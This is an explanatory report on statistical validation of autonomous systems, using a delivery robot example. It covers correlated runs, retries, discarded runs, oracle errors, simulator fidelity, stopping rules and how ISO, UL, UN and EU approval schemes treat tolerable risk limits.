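| Separate steps | 1,000 crossings and 736 replays instead of 29,956 crossings | An event can occur in another way, or the recordings do not represent the new robot |
| Near misses | an estimate of one contact in 32,000 crossings from 10,000 crossings | Serious events have different causes, or the curve does not continue as assumed |

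The sequential test should usually be the first choice, because testers can meet most of its requirements by freezing the software and writing down the boundaries. The methods that reduce the number of runs the most rely on the assumptions that are hardest to check. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the approaches they reviewed can fully replace road testing.

A tester can combine methods, but the total saving can be smaller than the sum of the separate savings. The campaign restricted to dangerous situations requires 598 runs. Counting 200 earlier clean runs would reduce that to about 400 if all 200 took place in dangerous situations. If they were ordinary encounters, only about four would have been dangerous, and the tester would still need about 594 runs.

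## Checking that the runs support the conclusion

If the delivery robot completes 299 runs without an event, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that it meets a 1% limit. This claim assumes that the runs are independent, the robot stays the same throughout, situations occur as often as in real use (the operational profile), the oracle is right, and the tester fixed the stopping rule in advance. If any of these assumptions is false, the chance of false acceptance can be much higher than 5%, and the tester can't tell from the final count.

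| What goes wrong in the 299-run plan | Chance that a robot exactly at the 1% limit passes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| The oracle detects only 90% of events | 7% |
| Half of the runs with an event are discarded as invalid and replaced | 22% |
| Engineers make up to four useless repairs, and the count starts again after each | 22% |
| Runs come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2 | up to 34% |
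| Events happen only at night, and the test has a quarter of the night runs it should | 47% |
| The tester repeats each failed run once and keeps the better result | 97% |

### Runs that resemble each other

Two runs are independent if the result of one says nothing about the result of the other. Ten crossings on the same afternoon, with the same low sun and the same smudge on the camera, probably aren't. Statisticians describe the resemblance with a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent runs and 1 if all the runs in a group always end the same way. For n runs in groups of m, the number of independent runs they are worth is roughly

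n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, 299 runs provide as much evidence as 299/2.8, or about 107, independent runs. They rule out only event probabilities above 2.8%, and the tester would need about 840 runs to show that the probability is below 1%. The formula is conservative, because a robot at the 1% limit passes 34% of the time only if its events occur in twos and threes within a few bad groups. Under the beta-binomial model, which statisticians often use for grouped data, it passes about 20% of the time.

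A clean campaign can't reveal the problem, because it contains no events that could cluster. The tester can instead look at a measurement from each run, such as the smallest distance to a pedestrian. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests the turning point test, which counts how many values are higher or lower than both of their neighbours. A hundred independent runs have about 65 turning points, usually between 57 and 73. If there are only 50, neighbouring runs resemble each other. The test can miss a slow drift, so plotting the values also helps.

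The same paper recommends starting every run from exactly the same state. For the robot, that means a full battery, a clean camera and freshly started software. Spreading the runs over different days and several robots also helps. But restarting before every run hides faults that build up over time. If customers' robots work all day without a restart, some of the test robots should too, and the tester should then treat each day's runs as one group.

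There is no simple rule for how much dependence between runs a test campaign can tolerate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that the effect of dependence ranges from negligible to too large to ignore. A system with no failures can even earn less confidence than one with some. A possible reason is that when results tend to repeat, a long series of successes may provide little more evidence than the first success, while a failure followed by successes shows that the results do change. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect.

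### Half a million verdicts on network equipment

Some of the best data on unstable verdicts come from Westermo, a Swedish company that makes network switches and routers for railways and power distribution. *Intermittently Failing Tests in the Embedded Systems Domain* (Strandberg, Ostrand and colleagues, 2020) analyses 270 nights of automatic tests on real hardware. The 5,212 test cases produced 532,069 verdicts, of which 98.9% were passes, 0.5% were fails and 0.6% were invalid.

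To find unstable test cases, they calculated the share of consecutive verdicts that differ. Eight verdicts make seven consecutive pairs, so a test case that changes verdict four times scores 4/7, or 0.57. About a quarter of the test cases changed verdict at least once in the nine months. Between 1% and 3% counted as intermittently failing, depending on the threshold.

Their averages also allow a rough check of whether the runs were independent. Given how often each test case passed, about 2% of verdicts would have differed from the one before if the runs had been independent. Only 1.1% did, so the failures came in streaks. This is unsurprising, since a fault can be introduced into the company's software one week and removed the next. As a result, a hundred nights of testing gave less evidence than a hundred independent runs would have.

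At Westermo, one fault used up a little of some resource each time certain tests ran, and caused a failure only when none was left. The scheduler ran recently failed tests first each night, when the resource was still plentiful. The failed test therefore passed, lost its priority and often did not run at all the next night, which made a consistent fault look random. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) likewise finds that flaky tests often fail together for the same reason.

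Another test checked a temperature sensor and worked for years until the company moved its laboratory. After that it failed occasionally, but only on equipment that was next to an air conditioner and had not yet warmed up. Here the test was wrong, so the engineers lowered both ends of the temperature range it accepted.

Strandberg and colleagues traced the causes of failures in 230 test cases. Sixteen of the causes were faults in the product, and all of these produced only intermittent failures. Westermo had probably caught the faults that caused consistent failures earlier, since this was a stable version of the software. A tester who discarded unstable tests as flaky would have missed all sixteen product faults.

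### Retries and discarded runs

Many programmers rerun an unstable test when it fails. If the delivery robot gets a second attempt after each failed run, it fails the campaign only if both attempts have an event. At the 1% limit, that happens in one run out of 10,000. A robot with an event probability of 10% would pass as often as a robot at 1% does without retries. With two retries, so would a robot at 22%, and if the tester repeats each failed run until it passes, every robot passes eventually. Strandberg and colleagues call retrying "risky and unwise" because it hides real faults. The tester should count the first valid attempt and use repeats only to investigate the cause of a failure.

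Discarding runs as invalid is a less obvious way to bias the result. If the tester discards half of the runs with an event and replaces them to reach 299 valid runs, a robot whose event rate is exactly at the limit passes 22% of the time. If the tester discards four fifths of them, the robot passes 55% of the time. This can happen without cheating, because a simulator may be more likely to crash when two objects overlap, as they do when the robot hits somebody.

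Westermo recorded 3,061 invalid verdicts and 2,673 fails. If one in ten of the invalid runs had contained an undetected failure, the number of failures would have been 11% higher. Unexpected behaviour of the product itself could also make a run invalid at Westermo, whereas under the delivery robot's rules a run stays valid if the robot's own software crashes.

The test system should number every start automatically and keep the log so that the tester can detect selective discarding. The tester can then compare how close the robot came to people in valid and invalid runs, and recalculate the campaign verdict with every invalid run counted as an event. If the verdict changes, somebody independent of the manufacturer should examine each invalid run.

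### When the oracle is wrong

If the oracle detects only 90% of events, the tester needs 332 clean runs instead of 299. The tester can measure the detection rate by staging dangerous runs with a dummy. If the oracle detects all of 29 staged events, the tester can be 95% confident that it detects more than 90% of events like these. The oracle may still miss other kinds of events, such as a close pass behind the robot where no camera is pointing.

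If the oracle raises a false alarm in 0.5% of runs, even a robot that never has an event will complete 299 runs without a recorded event only 22% of the time. The manufacturer may suggest allowing one event to make up for this. A robot at the limit would then pass 6% of the time if the false alarm rate is really 0.5%, which is tolerable. But if the oracle is better than expected and raises no false alarms, that robot would pass 20% of the time. Reviewing the flagged runs under the rules for overturning a verdict is safer than subtracting an expected number of false alarms.

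### Situations in the wrong proportions

Suppose 40% of the delivery robot's real trips take place after dark, but the test team prefers to work in daylight and makes only 30 of its 299 runs at night. The robot has an event in 2.5% of its night runs and never by day, so its event rate in real use is exactly at the 1% limit. It would pass this campaign 47% of the time, compared with 5% if 120 of the runs were at night, matching real use.

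This mistake is easy to see if the tester has recorded the conditions. A random sample of 299 trips would usually include between 103 and 136 night trips, so 30 is far too few. The best remedy is to draw the time, route and weather of each run at random from the operational profile before the campaign starts. The tester can also weight the runs afterwards, but 30 clean night runs only show that the event probability at night is below about 9.5%, and weighting cannot lower that bound.

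The profile can also change after the test. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving vehicle that has driven without failure in winter and now has to drive in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of its winter driving and 9% of its summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the vehicle fails in at most one situation out of 10,000. The assessor wants to know whether it fails in at most one situation out of 1,000 in summer.

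They use conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the least favourable prior that fits these statements, and report that 1,000 clean winter runs replace about 120 clean summer runs. After 200 summer runs, they give a confidence of 84.4% without the winter runs and 89.9% with them. Both figures appear too high, because some priors fit all the statements but give only 82.7% and 84.7%. In both sets of figures, the winter runs add some confidence, but far less than the same number of summer runs would.

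### When the robot or the test equipment changes

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the vehicle's software fixed and leave updates to future work, but updates are hard to avoid in practice. Even in the stable version that Strandberg and colleagues studied, the median period without a change to the software or the test code was one night.

In a safety campaign, engineers usually update the robot because an event has occurred. They repair the fault, and the tester starts counting again from zero. This is less strict than it seems, even though the robot loses credit for all its earlier clean runs. If the repairs achieve nothing, a robot at the 1% limit still reaches 299 clean runs in a row after about 1,920 runs on average.

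The tester can keep the total chance of false acceptance at 5% by dividing it among the attempts, with half for the first version, a quarter for the next and so on. The first version then needs 368 clean runs, the second 437 and the third 505. The rising number of runs gives the manufacturer a reason to repair the robot properly before trying again.

The runs of the old version no longer count towards the 299, but they are still useful. The situation that caused the event becomes a permanent test case, and the recordings can show whether the new software reacts differently to the same sensor data. What the tester learned about the streets and the oracle's mistakes still applies. The old runs do not show that the new version is free of new faults. The report should keep the old event, labelled with the version that caused it.

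Test equipment needs the same discipline. Huo and colleagues' scoring program mistakenly included padding in its averages. They treat the program as part of the system under test, so every change to it creates a new version. They also ran each of their 506 video tests under four settings that varied how much of the video the model uses at a time, and grouped the tests by how many settings gave the right answer.

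| Settings with the right answer | Cosmos 3 Nano | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| four (consistent pass) | 175 | 190 |
| three (pass that depends on the setting) | 111 | 38 |
| two (inconclusive) | 90 | 36 |
| one (fail that depends on the setting) | 76 | 38 |
| none (consistent fail) | 43 | 204 |
| incomplete | 11 | 0 |

Repeating one of these tests under the same setting gives the same result, so the tests are not flaky, but a tester who repeated one 299 times would still have only one run's worth of evidence. Running a test under all four settings doesn't give four independent runs either. V-JEPA 2 gave the same answer under all four in 394 of the 506 tests, so the extra settings often added little evidence.

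The classes are more useful for comparing versions. When Huo and colleagues deliberately changed how V-JEPA 2's score was calculated, 114 tests got worse and 100 got better. Checking only the majority answer would have missed 43 of the tests that got worse, such as those that fell from four right answers to three. The study covers only one set of artificial videos and two models, and Huo and colleagues have not yet tested whether the classes help engineers find faults.

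### Repairing a fault that comes and goes

An engineer who wants to fix a rare failure first has to reproduce it. Delta debugging shortens a failing test by removing part of it, checking whether the rest still fails, and repeating until nothing more can be removed. The usual version runs each shortened test once, which doesn't work if the failure occurs only some of the time.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* instead runs a shortened test up to 30 times and compares the failure's frequency and characteristics with those in the original test. The paper tried this on two systems. One assigns lifts to passengers with an algorithm that makes random choices, and its tests cover a whole day with thousands of passengers. The other is the Leo Rover robot, which follows a track in a simulator and sometimes leaves it.

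The shortened tests reproduced the failures more often than the originals in nearly every case, and at least as often in the rest. With the faster of the two basic methods, the rover's median reproduction rate was 100% on two tracks and above 80% on the third. The paper explains, plausibly, that small random differences have more time to add up in a long run, so removing the irrelevant part reduces the variation. However, the comparison accepts a shortened test when its failures do not differ significantly from the original's, and 30 runs may be too few to reveal a difference.

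A test that fails reliably also makes it easier to check a repair. If the original event occurs in one repeat out of 20, a useless repair will still be followed by 30 clean repeats 21% of the time. If a shortened test fails 80% of the time, a useless repair will be followed by two clean repeats only 4% of the time. Neither the 80% failure rate nor the clean repeats measure how often events occur on the street, so these runs belong in the engineers' notes, not among the 299.

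### Whether fixing faults makes the system safer

Test teams often look for faults by trying many different scenarios designed to be difficult. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that this practice leaves important questions open. Teams often stop when they have covered enough combinations of conditions, but neither coverage nor the number of repaired faults measures the remaining risk. In a study of large IBM systems, more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so repairing a hundred of them may prevent fewer failures than repairing one fault that causes failures often.

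To compare ways of testing, they use a simple model from software engineering. The system has one fault, which causes an event with probability q in a random real situation. If a test run triggers the fault, engineers remove it completely. After t runs drawn from the operational profile, the expected event probability is

q × (1 − q)ᵗ

If the team instead divides the t runs equally among n types of scenario, and only one type can trigger the fault, the expected value is

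q × (1 − d)^(t/n)

where d is the chance that a run of that type triggers it. Suppose q is 1% and the team makes 100 runs. With random runs, the expected event probability falls to 0.37%. With ten types of scenario and ten runs of each, the result depends on how common the dangerous type is. If it makes up 2% of real use, d is 50% and the expected event probability falls to 0.001%. If it makes up half of real use, d is only 2% and the expected value is still 0.82%.

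Designed scenarios work well for anticipated dangers that are rare in real use, and random runs work well for common ones. A team can use both, but only the random runs can be used directly in the 299-run calculation.

The expected event probability of 0.37% is also easy to misread, because it averages two possible cases. There is a 63% chance that the fault is gone and a 37% chance that it is still there and causes an event in 1% of runs. The average can therefore be well below the tolerable limit even when the robot has a large chance of exceeding that limit. The simple model also assumes that a repair never introduces a new fault. Zhao and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept and conclude that the decision to stop should depend on how much remaining risk the assessors will accept.

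### How closely a simulator must match the street

Large numbers of runs usually come from a simulator, so the tester also has to know whether events occur as often in the simulator as in reality. Zhao and colleagues propose a criterion called risk estimation fidelity. A simulator meets it if the event probabilities estimated from simulated and real runs differ by less than a chosen tolerance, with a chosen confidence.

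In an invented example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road runs (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated runs (2.25%). The simulator passes if there is at least 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other. The confidence is only 83%, so it fails. Another 2,000 simulated runs raise this to 91%, still too low. The engineers then improve the simulator, and it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs. It just passes, since 57 would have been too few.

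Next, 50,000 runs of the approved simulator give a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98%. This is a very precise estimate of the rate in the simulator, but the 500 road runs alone are compatible with a real rate anywhere from about 2.0% to 5.4%. More simulated runs reduce chance variation in the simulated result without reducing the difference between the simulator and the street.

A tolerance of two percentage points would be useless for the delivery robot, whose limit is 1%. A simulator that produced no events could pass the fidelity check while the real robot had twice as many events as allowed. Rare events are a worse problem, because the formula gives perfect agreement whenever both estimates are zero. If neither 500 road runs nor 2,000 simulated runs include a collision, even a simulator that cannot represent collisions would pass. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that small samples will normally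 contain no failures and that their approximation does not work when failures are rare.

They also point out that similar totals can hide different failures. A simulator might produce too many near misses with parked cars and none with cyclists. The tester should therefore compare rates for each kind of situation, and worry more about dangers missing from the simulation than about ones that occur only there.

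A second simulator provides a partial check. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* prioritizes test cases on which two simulators agree, because these are likely to be more reliable. For a safety count, disagreements also matter. If the robot hits a cyclist in only one simulator, the tester should repeat the situation on a test track with a dummy before deciding which simulator is wrong. Zhao and colleagues want the assessor to examine the simulator's physical models and how its engineers developed it, and to repeat the comparison as road data accumulate after release.

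## Reaching a decision on the system

One campaign for the delivery robot tests a single situation, in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van just before the crossing. The authority tolerates an unacceptable-risk event in fewer than 1% of such runs, and the delivery company wants at least 90% of missions to succeed.

### The plan

Before the first run, the tester freezes the software and writes down two acceptance numbers. To pass, the robot may have at most two unacceptable-risk events and at most 50 failed missions in 628 valid runs. Each number keeps the chance of false acceptance at or below 5%.

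A dummy on a moving platform represents the pedestrian. A program draws the dummy's speed, its distance and the time of day at random from the operational profile. At 20 minutes per run, the campaign takes about 210 hours.

After each unacceptable-risk event, the tester pauses until the safety engineers know the cause and agree that testing can continue with the same software. The third event rules out acceptance, but testing continues to the planned 628 runs because a full count gives the engineers a better estimate and only the dummy could be hit.

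### Two verdicts from the same runs

The campaign ends with these results:

| Run verdict | Runs |
|---|---|
| pass | 587 |
| mission failed, acceptable risk | 34 |
| unacceptable risk, mission achieved | 4 |
| invalid | 3 |

The robot achieved its mission in 591 of the 625 valid runs, or 94.6%. The 34 failures are well below the 50 allowed, so a tester who looked only at the mission would accept the robot. The tester would still accept it after counting only the 587 clean passes (93.9%), because the four dangerous runs would fall within a 10% allowance meant for late parcels.

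The robot fails on risk because it had four events in 625 runs, two more than the acceptance number. Its observed rate of 0.64% is below the 1% limit, but a robot with a true rate of exactly 1% would have four or fewer events in 25% of such campaigns. The result is therefore not convincing evidence that this robot's true rate is below the limit.

This result is no evidence that the robot is too dangerous either. A robot exactly at the risk limit would have four or more events in 628 runs 87% of the time, and the tester would need to see at least 12 to show that this robot exceeds the limit. The 90% interval for the true event probability runs from 0.22% to 1.46%, which includes the limit. The robot has passed on mission success, but the risk verdict is undecided, so the robot stays off the street.

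### The three invalid runs

In all three invalid runs, the external camera stopped recording before the robot reached the dummy. Because the plan requires 628 valid runs, the tester repairs the camera and repeats each invalid run with the settings the program had drawn for it.

Here the three repeats cannot change either verdict. They could raise the number of events from four to at most seven, which is still undecided. Even if all three missions failed, the total would be only 37 failures.

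The three missing runs would have mattered in a closer campaign. If the other 625 runs had produced two events, the manufacturer might have asked the authority to overlook the missing three. A robot at the limit has at most two events in 625 runs 5.1% of the time, so the campaign would have missed its 5% target by a tenth of a percentage point. More importantly, one event when those three runs were repeated would have reversed the decision.

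### Why the tester cannot continue to 913

The manufacturer may ask to extend the test to 913 runs, because a fixed plan of that length allows four events. Once the tester has repeated the three invalid runs without another event, the robot would need only 285 more runs without an event to reach that total. The request sounds reasonable because the software is the same and the old runs are valid.

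However, like any unplanned extension, it gives a bad robot extra chances to pass. The tester would have accepted the robot after 628 runs if there had been two events. If there had been three, the manufacturer would presumably have asked to continue to 773 runs, where the fixed plan allows three events. A robot at the limit therefore has three chances to pass, and its total chance of acceptance rises from 5% to 8.1%. If the manufacturer could keep extending the campaign after every event, such a robot would almost certainly pass eventually, although it might take an enormous number of runs.

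The tester could have planned an extension from the start. Under one such plan, the robot passes after 628 runs if there was at most one event. Otherwise, testing continues to 928 runs, and the robot passes if there were at most four events in total. This keeps the chance of false acceptance just under 5%. A robot with an event probability of 0.2% would pass about 96% of the time, compared with 87% under the original plan, and would need about 730 runs on average. The drawback is that a robot with two events can no longer pass at 628 runs.

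The authority promised that at most 5% of robots at the limit would pass, and this promise depends on when the tester may stop. A Bayesian statistician may object that the stopping rule does not change the evidence. With a uniform prior, 912 runs with four events give 95% confidence in the 1% limit, regardless of when the tester checked the results. This reasoning is coherent, but it does not keep the pass rate for robots at the limit to 5%. An authority that prefers the Bayesian answer should say so before the campaign.

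### What each option does to the evidence

Suppose all four events happened when low sun shone into the robot's camera. Only 90 of the 625 valid runs took place in that light. If the light made no difference, all four events would fall in those 90 runs only about once in 2,500 campaigns, so the engineers have good reason to suspect glare.

The engineers can repair the robot, for instance by adding a sun hood and making it slow down when the image is too bright, and then test it again. As after any repair, the count of runs restarts from zero, but the 90 low-sun runs show them where to look for any remaining fault.

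The second campaign should be stricter than the first, because the first has already used up the 5% chance of false acceptance. If the second allows a 1% chance, the tester needs 838 runs with at most two events. A robot at the limit in both campaigns would then have about a 6% chance of passing either one. If the repair removes three quarters of the events, lowering the true probability from 0.64% to 0.16%, the robot has an 85% chance of passing the second campaign.

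Restricting the operating conditions keeps more of the old evidence. De Gelder and Op den Camp give the example of a vehicle that fails only the tests in low light, which the assessor could recommend for use between sunrise and sunset. For the delivery robot, barring operation in low sun would leave 535 clean runs, more than the 299 needed for a 1% limit.

The tester chose the restriction after seeing where the events were, which makes a pass by chance more likely. If the log contains ten unrelated yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it was a weekday, and each applies to half the runs, four events will all fall on the same side of at least one condition 74% of the time. The other side then has about 314 clean runs and appears to pass. Low sun is much more convincing than weekdays because it is rare in the log and can blind a camera. The tester should still confirm the restriction with new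 runs. Requiring 459 clean runs would limit the chance of false acceptance in that second test to 1%.

The robot must also detect when it is about to leave the permitted conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, requires this of cars and vans. The vehicle must detect conditions such as light intensity and time of day, anticipate leaving the permitted range, and stop in a safe state when it reaches the boundary. The delivery robot therefore needs another test to check that it stops in a safe place when the sun comes out, because stopping in the middle of the road would also be dangerous.

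The tester can also gather more evidence on the unchanged robot, as long as they plan a new campaign instead of extending the old one. The earlier runs can still be used to estimate the event rate and decide the new campaign's length, but they don't count towards its acceptance number. A new campaign would probably be a waste of time, because if the true event probability is the observed 0.64%, the robot has only about a 10% chance of passing the 838-run campaign.

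Finally, the authority can reject the robot. This leaves all the evidence intact, but the record should state that the risk verdict was undecided and should be visible to other authorities. Otherwise, a manufacturer could submit the same robot to ten towns, and a robot whose risk is exactly at the limit would pass in at least one of them 40% of the time.

In this case, the best decision is to refuse approval for now, let the manufacturer repair the robot and carry out the 838-run campaign. The engineers have a specific problem to fix, the glare, and a delivery service that has to stop whenever the sun is low would be little use in winter.

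### When one event is enough

The four events so far were close passes at walking pace. Suppose instead that one of them was a blind crossing in front of a real cyclist, who swerved into the path of a lorry and was lucky to survive. The total would still be four and the verdict against the 1% limit still undecided.

But the company's limit for dangerous crossings was one in 100,000. A robot at that limit would have only a 0.6% chance of at least one dangerous crossing in 628 runs. A single one therefore shows that the robot exceeds the stricter limit, as long as the tester defined this severity class before the campaign.

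Some reasons to stop testing also need no calculation. If the log shows that the robot never detected the cyclist, the engineers have found a fault that could kill someone, and another hundred runs would mainly put more cyclists at risk. The authority can fail the robot early at any time, because doing so cannot increase the chance of false acceptance, but it needs a rule agreed in advance to pass the robot early.

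### What approval schemes ask for

The campaign took the 1% limit as given, but in practice somebody has to choose it. The main approval schemes, which are mostly written for road vehicles, leave much of that choice to the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a June 2026 status report for the UN's vehicle-regulation forum lists delivery robots as a use case that may need its own category in future.

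ISO 21448 comes closest to the method used here. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, the developer first sets an acceptance criterion for what level of risk is reasonable, then derives a validation target for what the tests must show. The standard lists several ways to justify the criterion, such as arguing that the new system is at least as safe as existing ones, that it prevents more harm than it causes, or that reducing the risk further would not be reasonable.

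Imagine that a town's bicycle couriers ride 2 million kilometres a year and injure 20 pedestrians, or one per 100,000 kilometres. The robot's manufacturer adds a safety factor of two, so the acceptance criterion is one injury per 200,000 kilometres. At 95% confidence, the validation target is about 600,000 kilometres without an injury, or a million deliveries of 600 metres each. The standard contains a similar calculation for emergency braking, based on how often human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The standard allows statistical claims, but the limit would have been different with a different comparison.

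UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, asks for a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer supports each safety claim with evidence. Statistical results can serve as evidence. After release, the developer has to keep checking whether the claims still hold. But the standard does not set a tolerable limit or a required number of runs. In a safety case for the delivery robot, the 628 runs could support the claim about punctuality but not the claim about risk.

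The UN rules also rely on a safety case. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on automated driving on 24 June 2026, as Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports. Countries can incorporate it into their own law. A parallel UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It is not in force as of October 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027.

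According to UN News (2026), these rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, credible test environments and continuous monitoring after release, and to demonstrate that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, notes that the draft does not prescribe a single performance metric.

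The countries are still discussing how to interpret the benchmark of a "competent and careful human driver". In May 2026, the UK proposed that each manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies this level of safety, with different approaches allowed (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). SAE, an engineering association, proposed that performance problems found after release should count as an unreasonable risk only on the basis of their frequency and severity (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). That would bring the rules closer to a statistical criterion, but it would not set a maximum acceptable frequency.

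The EU's 2022 regulation is more specific, defining unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, and a footnote suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death. If Waymo's cars averaged 25 miles per hour, their 271 million driverless miles would amount to about 11 million hours. Manufacturers may use another method if they can show it rules out unreasonable risk, and they have to report the uncertainty of their results.

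The regulation combines this with fixed rules. At up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The self-driving van described earlier would have braked from 36 to about 14 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a lorry. That reduction of about 22 km/h satisfies the second rule, but the van could still violate the regulation's requirement to anticipate such situations and drive accordingly.

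For automated valet parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) instead lets the approval authority set the pass and fail criteria. The vehicle must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. This is reasonable for a car that moves at no more than 30 km/h and can nearly always stop, but no number of collision-free tests can prove that a collision will never happen.

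The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government test teams and covers only military systems. It recommends quantifying risks, certifying systems for particular tasks, and using assurance cases, which resemble safety cases. It also warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often incomplete, subjective or untestable. The guidebook states that it is not a directive, so it cannot impose a limit on tolerable risk.

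| Scheme | Statistical claims | Who sets the tolerable limit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | accepted, with a worked example | the developer, within the law |
| UL 4600 | accepted as evidence in a safety case | the developer, who has to justify it |
| UN rules | possible in a safety case | no numerical limit; the manufacturer argues that the risk is reasonable |
| EU regulation of 2022 | accepted, with a suggested death rate | the manufacturer, except that the authority sets the criteria for valet parking tests |
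| US defence guidebook | recommended | left to those responsible for each system |

A manufacturer usually knows more about its system than the authority does, which is a good reason to let it propose the limit. But it has to do so before the campaign. With a limit of 1.5% instead of 1%, the delivery robot would have passed with its four events in 628 runs.
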